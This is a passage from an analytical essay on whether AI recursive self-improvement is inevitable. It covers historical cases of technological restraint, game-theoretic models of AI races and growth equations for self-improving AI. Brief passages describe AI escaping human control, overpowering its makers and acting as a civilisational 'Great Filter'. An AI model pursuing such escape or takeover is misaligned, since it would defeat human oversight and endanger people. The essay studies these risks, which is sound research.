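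Assadi also warns against taking too much comfort from recent history. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks relaxing the rules would make those countries more competitive. Rich societies can afford such choices, and technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate every losing practice. If growth and technological change eventually slow down, societies may no longer be able to sustain choices that make them less competitive.

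### A civilisation is not an agent

The main objection to premise 2 is that a civilisation does not choose as an agent does, so a means can be useful to every member without the civilisation adopting it. In the 1970s, each fisher in Alanya, Turkey, could have gained by fishing more, but together they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered locations. They drew lots for starting places, moved to the next location each day, and policed the system themselves. Assadi uses this case, from Elinor Ostrom's work, to show that people can coordinate without a state. It is also an example of a community declining a means that would have served each of its members.

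A defender of premise 2 could answer that RSI is different because a single group that breaks ranks is enough to start it. That may be true, but the answer relies on premise 3. Testing premise 2 on its own requires applying it to a civilisation that has no rivals.

In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom notes that when one country stopped growing in the past, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A government that controlled every laboratory on its planet and was content with things as they are would have no outside competitor. It would be what he calls a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the top. He adds that new surveillance technology might also protect it from revolt.

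Such a government might still want RSI for its own purposes, but it would have less reason than most to take the risk because it already expects to do well. Waiting would not be very dangerous either. Dick cites an estimate that an impact large enough to bring down civilisation might happen once every 300,000 years. The chance of one during a thousand-year delay is therefore about 0.3%, and a government could use the time to build defences by ordinary engineering.

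It is harder to say whether the government could keep refusing RSI, because some of its ministries, factions or successors may want it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long institutions might last, argues that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could prevent rivals from arising and keep to its goals for millions of years. It could also halt technological progress, but if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

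However, the argument depends on the institution already having artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A civilisation that needed AGI to enforce its ban would have gone most of the way to RSI before it could safely stop. Forethought thinks less capable AI, or the right mix of other technologies, might be enough, though. The study is mainly about what is feasible, not what is likely, and it makes an exception for meeting a stronger alien civilisation, which would bring rivalry back.

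The contented government remains a problem for the claim that recursive self-improvement is inevitable, because neither the Intelligence Principle nor the completion conjecture rules it out. The weaker claim that civilisations tend towards self-improvement is largely unaffected, since such governments may be rare. Assadi points out that no single state has ever ruled the whole world.

### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

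Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868) came fairly close to this test. One government had subdued its rivals and nearly closed the country to outsiders. Japan is also a popular example of a society that gave up a powerful technology, thanks to *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English.

In *A Giant Step Back*, the historian Richard Watt (1979) reviews Perrin's book on guns in Japan. Portuguese sailors brought two guns to the country in 1543, and by 1575 one army could put 10,000 gunners into a battle. According to Perrin, the Japanese went back to the sword after 1603, mainly because the samurai hated facing peasants who had quickly learned to shoot. The government monopolised gun-making and permitted very little of it. Perrin concluded that technology is controllable, but Watt was "not at all sure" that a closed feudal nation in a long peace could prove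 that.

Japanese historians reject the claim that guns disappeared. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) brings together their findings. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for killing animal pests, and often had more than the warriors did. Records from the Matsumoto domain in 1687 show that villagers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns held by villagers increased from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641.

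People did largely stop shooting at one another. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to annihilate any village that fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. Lords and villagers came to an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, and villagers who took guns to a protest used them for signalling. Villages also controlled gun use themselves, and one refused to let a man keep using his gun because the other villagers thought him selfish.

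Sources agree less about gun manufacture. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, published by Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), describes tight restrictions on making and owning guns, though gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate. A blog essay by lupusyonderboy, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes historians who disagree. Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman hold that guns lost their importance because the wars ended, while Alexander Astroth holds that the government deliberately ended gun-making and innovation.

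This dispute over why guns stopped improving matters more for RSI than the number of guns does, because RSI is itself a process of improvement. If Lorge and Totman are right, the case is a poor guide to RSI. Military guns are useful mainly against an enemy, so peace removed most of the demand for better ones, whereas people at peace would still want RSI for the new medicines and greater wealth it might bring. If Astroth is right, a government held back a technology that its subjects still owned and used, which is much closer to a ban on RSI. Either way, restraint depended on a central authority strong enough to keep the peace.

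Japan's restraint on arms lasted about 250 years, for as long as the country could keep foreign rivals out. After Commodore Perry's American ships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend themselves against other nations, and they eventually ordered a general rearmament.

### What the silence of the sky can show

If every technological civilisation is drawn into RSI, others may already have been through it. Searches for other civilisations have so far found nothing. The physicist Frank Tipler and others argued that a civilisation with space travel should be able to colonise the galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. No civilisation appears to have done so, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

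Some explanations for why we have not detected other civilisations make RSI the cause. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites Michael Garrett's suggestion that superintelligent AI is a "Great Filter", a barrier few civilisations get past, because the AI arrives before they have settled other planets. This works only if the AI also perishes or stays at home, since a surviving AI could spread through the galaxy itself. Dick proposes that artificial minds are common but have little reason to signal to beings like us, and need not live near Sun-like stars, where people have tended to look. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also proposes an explanation based on AI and quiet expansion, using conceptual analysis and no new data.

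Other explanations for why we have not detected alien civilisations do not require RSI. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes that technology may reach limits well short of what science fiction imagines, which would make civilisations harder to detect and give them less motive to explore. *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (2020) remarks that some 60 years of SETI is too short a time to expect success.

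| Possible reason for the silence | What it would mean for the claim about RSI |
|---|---|
| No other technological civilisations exist nearby | There are no other cases to learn from |
| Technology reaches its limits early | RSI is impossible or soon runs out |
| RSI destroys civilisations before they spread | RSI is common |
| RSI produces minds that stay quiet | RSI is common |
| Civilisations choose to hold back | Restraint can work |
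| People have not searched for long enough | Nothing yet |

We would expect the silence in every row, so it gives little help in choosing among them. It does count against holding three beliefs together: that technological civilisations are common and old, that nearly all of them start RSI, and that RSI leads to expansion visible from Earth. Someone who holds the first two has to explain why the expansion is hard to see. The Intelligence Principle can explain this, but the silence is not evidence for the principle, because an empty galaxy would look the same.

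That leaves humanity, which has started RSI in the inclusive sense. This one case is compatible with very different frequencies of RSI among technological civilisations. A civilisation picked at random would have an even chance of having started RSI if half of them did, and a one in twenty chance if only 5% did, which is unlikely but not astonishing.

Humanity is not a randomly chosen civilisation either. People began to debate whether RSI is inevitable because they had computers and could see how it might happen. A civilisation that had turned away from computing long before would have had little reason to ask the question.

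## Why rivals may build self-improving AI that none of them wants

Premise 3 concerns civilisations in which no single government controls every laboratory. It holds that abstention by most rivals will not stop RSI.

That is true as long as at least one rival is willing to go ahead. But if every rival would prefer that nobody build self-improving AI, it isn't obvious why any of them would build it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation that holds only under certain conditions.

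### One race, three possible games

Suppose two developers can each build a self-improving AI or hold off. If both hold off, each gets a payoff of 6, where a higher number means a better outcome for that developer. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 3.

Each developer then does better by building, whatever the other does. If the other holds, building yields 10 instead of 6, and if the other builds, it yields 3 instead of 0. So both build and get 3, although both could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians devised in 1950 at the US research organisation RAND. It is named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet they would both be better off staying silent than if both betrayed. Promising to stay silent doesn't help,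 since each would gain by breaking the promise.

Now suppose that building has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe worth −20 to each developer, in place of the payoffs above. A lone builder has an expected payoff of 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*. This is more than the 6 from holding only if *p* is below 4/30, or about 13%. Above that, a developer who is sure the other will hold does best to hold too.

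If the other developer builds, however, building is still the better choice. A developer who holds can expect −20*p*, and one who builds can expect 3(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which is higher unless catastrophe is certain. The risk of catastrophe is the same either way, but building brings a share of any benefits. When *p* is above 13%, therefore, both holding and both building are stable outcomes. This is an assurance game (also called a "stag hunt", "trust dilemma" or "coordination game"), in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to.

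So far we have assumed that a second builder adds no risk. In practice it might add a good deal, since two systems could go wrong and two teams would be in a hurry. Suppose the risk is 20% with one builder and 35% with two. If the other developer builds, holding gives −4 and building gives −5.05. Holding is now better whatever the other does, so neither developer needs assurance that the other will hold. With these payoffs, this happens once the risk from two builders exceeds about 30%.

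| Expected payoff | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% | 20% with one builder, 35% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, if both hold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A lone builder | 8.5 | 4 | 4 |
| A developer who holds while the other builds | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Each developer, if both build | 1.85 | −1.6 | −5.05 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Holding is always better |

The developers act on their beliefs about the risk, so those beliefs determine which game they are playing. They may also disagree. If one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 25%, the first will build whatever the second does. The second would hold back if it could trust the first to do the same, but because it can't, it does better to build too, unless it thinks a second builder would add a lot of danger.

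Partial progress on safety could therefore leave both developers worse off. Suppose both are holding when building would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and researchers then halve that risk. A lone builder can now expect 7, which is more than the 6 from holding, so each is tempted to build. If both build, each can expect only 0.7, and the world faces a 10% risk of catastrophe that it had been avoiding.

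### What changes the threshold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the first two of these games in a model of two countries. Each country develops AGI at an ordinary or an accelerated pace. Accelerating improves its chance of coming first but creates an expected harm that both countries share. If coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, that increase is worth 20 to it. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm to each is below 20, and in an assurance game if it is above 20. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds no risk, and note that the game would change if it did.

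*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, responds to the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The essay sets the value of nobody building at zero, so 50% is the right threshold only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a developer that expects its rival to hold back has no fear of losing.

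The worse it is to lose, the more a developer must trust its rival before holding back. In the example with a 20% risk, a developer should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 55% likely to do the same. If losing to a lone builder were as bad as the catastrophe, that threshold would rise to 90%. Mutual restraint would still be stable once reached, but it would be much harder to reach.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can differ in capability, as real rivals usually do. Each state races or pauses, and one of them eventually gets superintelligence whatever they choose. The model treats this as safe unless the winner raced, in which case there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called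 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

When two evenly matched states compete in a winner-take-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas make a mutual pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That ratio must reach about 8.9 before pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can count on winning a sprint.

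In the model, the leader may also pause while the laggard races, which cannot happen between equals who share the same beliefs. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has little reason to add risk, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake. This is the plainest case of premise 3, since the more capable developer's restraint does not stop the other from racing.

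The expected time until AGI also affects whether rivals cooperate. If they play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, each can deter the other from defecting by threatening to defect in every later round. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end the game, so this threat works only while AGI looks distant. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the rivals can expect 19 more years of whatever their current policies bring them. If the chance is 50%, they can expect one. An agreement that relies on this threat is therefore easiest to keep when it seems least urgent, and even then only if restraint benefits the rivals more than racing does in the meantime. That condition may be hard to meet in a commercial market, where a company that speeds up has better products to sell long before it reaches AGI.

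### How far rivals cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. They assume that every team is building AI, with no option to hold back, and ask how careful each will be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works rather than causing a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore brings a 30% risk of disaster.

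A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose total safety. The winner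 is therefore less careful when there are more teams, when enmity is greater, or when skill matters less.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but to protect its lead it lowers its safety level until the runner-up would gain nothing by taking even greater risks to overtake it. With full enmity, that safety level equals the size of the lead. A team ahead by 0.3 therefore accepts a 70% risk of disaster, and one ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

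The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The first row is the safest in both columns because two teams that are nearly tied but don't know it have no special reason to hurry. The ranking of the other two rows can change. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

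Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. It can make the race safer only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and one of them is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five uninformed teams and a µ of 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

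The model gives no direct support to premise 3, since nobody in it can decline to build. It also treats disaster as no worse than the victory of a hated rival, which leaves out the fear that creates an assurance game. It does suggest why a race might be much more dangerous than the technology itself, because a team with no rivals would have no reason to skimp on safety. Its finding that knowing how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous is easy to misapply to treaties. In an assurance game, knowing that a rival is holding back makes restraint possible.

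### When well-meaning developers disagree

Somebody may build self-improving AI even if there is no rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who care only about the common good, each of whom could take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because only one agent has to overrate it. Stuart Armstrong opens his reply, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), with a similar effect at auctions, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

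Suppose that building self-improving AI would be a mistake, and that each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough to build. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 41%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With 72 independent developers, the chance would be over 99.9%.

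The true figure must be lower. Most of those projects could not have built a leading system, and Roussel and colleagues model only two players on the grounds that few actors have the computing power and talent. Developers also read the same research and talk to one another, so their mistakes aren't independent. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would increase the number of possible unilateralists.

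Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's remedy is a principle of conformity, under which agents give some weight to the group's judgement before acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that there is much to remedy. Conformity would also stop useful things that most people wrongly think harmful. This drawback seems easier to accept for RSI than for publishing an unpopular theory, because a group that holds back too long can still go ahead later, but may be unable to undo a loss of control over its AI.

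### What states might be willing to risk

States may also understand the danger and build anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that a population of AI systems carries out without people, which is close to full RSI. In its example, an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made AI development only ten times faster than it is today, a decade of development would take a year.

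*Superintelligence Strategy* calls recursive self-improvement "a powerful lure for states seeking to overtake their rivals". A recursion that produced superintelligence might give one state a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over the rest. A milder one could still give it a lead that lasted for years. The paper argues that starting a recursion at full speed with present safeguards would probably lead to a loss of control, but predicts that some states will be tempted anyway. It compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who thought the same way about AI might accept a risk of 10% or more.

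Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the first atomic test. Some of the scientists feared it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Germany had already surrendered, so the scientists were no longer racing the enemy they had feared most.

The opposing view is that racing makes no sense because nobody can win. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI development "a race to suicide". It argues that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so a government that understood this would want a treaty out of fear for its own survival. Even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them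 on its enemies. In the two-developer example, this means setting *p* near 100%, where even a lone builder can expect about −20.

The two sides agree on more than it seems. The companion concedes that a reckless state might gamble if it believed it had a 95% chance of gaining great wealth and power and a 5% chance of causing everyone's death. With a 5% risk, the two-developer example is also a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides disagree mainly about what leaders will come to believe, which the companion leaves open.

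Leaders may well discount the risk. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. They add that decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will always work, and that early success in controlling AI could breed the same complacency. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that armies want some of the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking.

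A leader's own interests can also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues mention America's four-year presidential election cycle, which rewards short-term decisions. One commenter on the LessWrong essay added that superintelligence might let a leader who would otherwise die of old age live almost indefinitely.

Expert forecasts fall on both sides of the 13% threshold in the example, so a leader could not use them to settle whether mutual restraint is stable. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while earlier surveys put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The threshold also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it were worth −90 instead of −20, the threshold would fall to 4%, and even the median forecast would make mutual restraint stable. Two leaders who accepted the same forecast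 could therefore have different incentives if one of them minded extinction more.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that the risk is on the political agenda, but not that any government rates it highly enough to give up the chance of winning the AI race. In September 2026 President Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

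### Whether belief in a race helps to cause one

In an assurance game, each side's expectations of the other can be enough to start a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. The United States regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. That would give China good reason to go ahead too, as the Americans had feared. If the United States had put that chance at 5% instead of 20%, it would have done better to hold back, even with the same technology and aims.

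Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is an assurance game and that supporters of racing should agree. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might go to war to stop the project, an AI that escaped control could overpower its makers, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. A state that believes in the advantage should therefore take these dangers seriously and prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman do not show that states will reason this way, and a government that wanted the advantage might overlook the dangers.

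What rivals expect of each other matters much less outside the assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides build regardless of what they expect the other to do. If a second builder would add enough danger, both hold back. Telling rivals that a race is unavoidable can cause one only if they think the risk is fairly high but not overwhelming.

The story that China is racing to reach superintelligence first is already influential in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission assumed that a race was under way, but Rendall and colleagues doubt it. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not suggest to them that it is trying to get there first. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who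 concluded that US-associated actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the idea that China is in such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in a competitive policy. The US government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would be strange in an all-out race. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

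Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, is more pessimistic about China's intentions. He believes that China is determined to close the gap in computing power and is interested in safeguards mostly as a way to blunt the American lead. Critics of a moratorium also point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a company's plan rather than the state's, but under premise 3 a company would be enough. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about secret programmes in either country.

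All this suggests that American talk of a race goes beyond the public evidence about China. Showing that the talk has made anyone race would require an example of a government or company that changed its plans because of it. Rendall and colleagues warn that such talk could lead China to race, which is plausible because the mechanism is so simple.

The same mechanism applies to the claim that RSI is inevitable. A government that accepts the claim has to assume that some rival will build self-improving AI regardless of what the government does. In an assurance game, the best response to a rival that builds is to build too. If enough governments reasoned this way, RSI would arrive and the claim would look correct, even if all of them could have held back.

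Choosing to believe the opposite would be reckless, however, because in the example with a 20% risk, a developer that wrongly trusts its rival gets −4, while one that builds alongside it gets −1.6. Each side needs some evidence that the other is holding back, but not certainty. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

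## Whether self-improvement sustains itself once begun

The games between rivals had fixed payoffs, but RSI might change them as it proceeds. Premise 4 is that RSI, once begun, reinforces itself, either because each gain speeds up the next (the technical reading) or because it gives developers more reason to continue (the social reading). RSI in the inclusive sense is already under way, so there are now measurements to compare with the theory.

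### An equation for the feedback

Economic models of RSI often start from one equation, which Ord takes as his own starting point:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* measures how capable AI is, and *dA/dt* is how fast *A* is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed at which it rises, which gives exponential growth, like compound interest. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity on a particular date, marked on a graph by a vertical line called a vertical asymptote.

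To estimate *r*, researchers draw on the economist Charles Jones's theory of how ideas accumulate. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let *A* measure how efficiently they use those computers. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run. Under these assumptions, *r* = 1 + λ − β.

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because people or machines that work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.7 times as fast.
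- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers then more than make up for the harder problems.

Suppose λ is 0.75, *k* is 0.5 per year and *A* starts at 1. If β is 0.25, then *r* is 1.5 and *A* after *t* years is 1/(1 − *t*/4)². If β is 1.25, then *r* is 0.5 and *A* is (1 + *t*/4)².

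| Years | *A* if *r* = 0.5 | *A* if *r* = 1 | *A* if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The three columns are still close after one year. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before when *r* is 1.5, and about 41% longer when *r* is 0.5. Even at 0.5, progress never stops, and *A* reaches 16 after 12 years.

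Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. People who use the equation think it might describe events well for a while, until growth reaches some limit. He also points out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and does not address whether the systems become more intelligent.

### Why the length of each round matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They design a system, train it, test it and use it to help design the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. He compares the process to the howl that builds when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short to notice. In RSI, a step may last months or years.

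Ord proves that *A* can reach infinity by some date only if the gains add up without limit and generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If generation times do not shrink that fast, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite however large the gains are.

"Fast enough" is a demanding condition. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The rounds become arbitrarily short, and about 12,400 of them fit into the first ten years, but there is no date by which infinitely many have finished. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. *A* would then reach infinity even if each round added only the same small amount.

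In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which the condition holds. He imagined AI systems taking over the research that had been doubling computer speed at regular intervals. When computers double in speed, the AI systems also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third half a year, and after 4 years the speed is infinite.

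Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. Every later doubling takes three months. At the four-year mark, where Solomonoff's sequence reaches infinity, speed has risen 32-fold. After ten years it has risen about 537 million-fold, while computers that had kept doubling in speed every two years would be 32 times as fast. With the three-month minimum, speed never becomes infinite but still grows exponentially, doubling eight times as often as it did at first.

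Ord thinks such floors are likely. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) takes months, and a successor to today's best chip-making machines might take decades. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI takes over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

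This makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* would eventually grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. The first few months might still look like the approach to a vertical asymptote. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

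### Ideas that get harder to find

The usual objection to an intelligence explosion is that each improvement makes the next one harder. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) applies this objection to a model of Bostrom's, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If a system's effort rises with its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall let recalcitrance rise with intelligence too. A system twice as intelligent then puts in roughly twice the effort against twice the resistance and gains about as much per year as before, so growth is linear, as in the earlier equation when *r* is 0.

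Benthall also asked how a system could get better at prediction, which almost any task requires. He considered a system that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It could apply the rule more accurately, until it applied it exactly, or faster, up to the limits of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs without evidence. The remaining option is better data, which it has to collect from the outside world. There is therefore a limit to how much a system can improve by rewriting its own software, and to pass that limit it needs more hardware and more data.

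Benthall's argument is a good one against a program that becomes superintelligent alone in a sealed box. It is weaker against the form of recursive self-improvement companies are pursuing, because those companies buy chips and gather data all the time. A limit also matters little until a system gets near it, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far present systems are from perfect use of their data and hardware. He describes his argument as "not a decisive" one.

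In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence, argues from the history of research, relying partly on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. They estimated that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If other fields follow the same pattern, a growing supply of AI researchers might only keep progress steady.

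The chip figures show that β is above zero, but growth depends on whether β is larger than λ. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies chip density about a million times. If AI systems had done the research, and their number had grown in line with chip density, the supply of researchers would have risen a million-fold while the number needed rose only 18-fold, and chip research would have sped up enormously. This overstates the speed-up, because chip-makers also needed ever more expensive factories, which extra researchers cannot replace. But it shows that ideas can get much harder to find without *r* falling below 1.

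Nobody has a comparable 40-year record for AI research. Returns to AI research could be better than those to chip research, because software needs no factory, or worse, because large experiments need computers that may be in short supply.

### A strong pull without an explosion

Premise 4 does not depend on how this dispute ends. Even if *r* is 0.5, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, a developer that uses every efficiency gain to run more AI researchers pulls further ahead of a rival that starts from the same point but keeps its research workforce at the original size. After four years the first developer has an *A* of 4 and the rival has 2.7, a ratio of about 1.5. After twelve years they have 16 and 5.5, a ratio of about 2.9, although progress has slowed at both companies throughout.

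A rival that could copy the leader's ideas would fall behind more slowly. But the example shows that the disadvantage of staying out of RSI can grow steadily even while RSI fizzles in the technical sense.

The attractor version of the claim therefore depends more on whether developers who use AI in their research advance faster than those who don't, and less on whether *r* is above 1.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

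Much of the early evidence comes from *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, and 80% or more in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

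The value of an eightfold rise in code depends on the rest of the work. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the effect with a standard economic formula in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. He estimated that if coding used to take half of researchers' time, eight times as much code would make them about 2.8 times as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

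One commenter on his analysis considered the opposite extreme, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of human thought. Since thinking took up half the time, even instant coding would then only double both output and the amount of code, which doesn't fit an eightfold rise in code. Either code doesn't always need that much thought, or much of the new code is work nobody would have bothered with before. Another comment describes something like the second case, in which teams can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as they used to.

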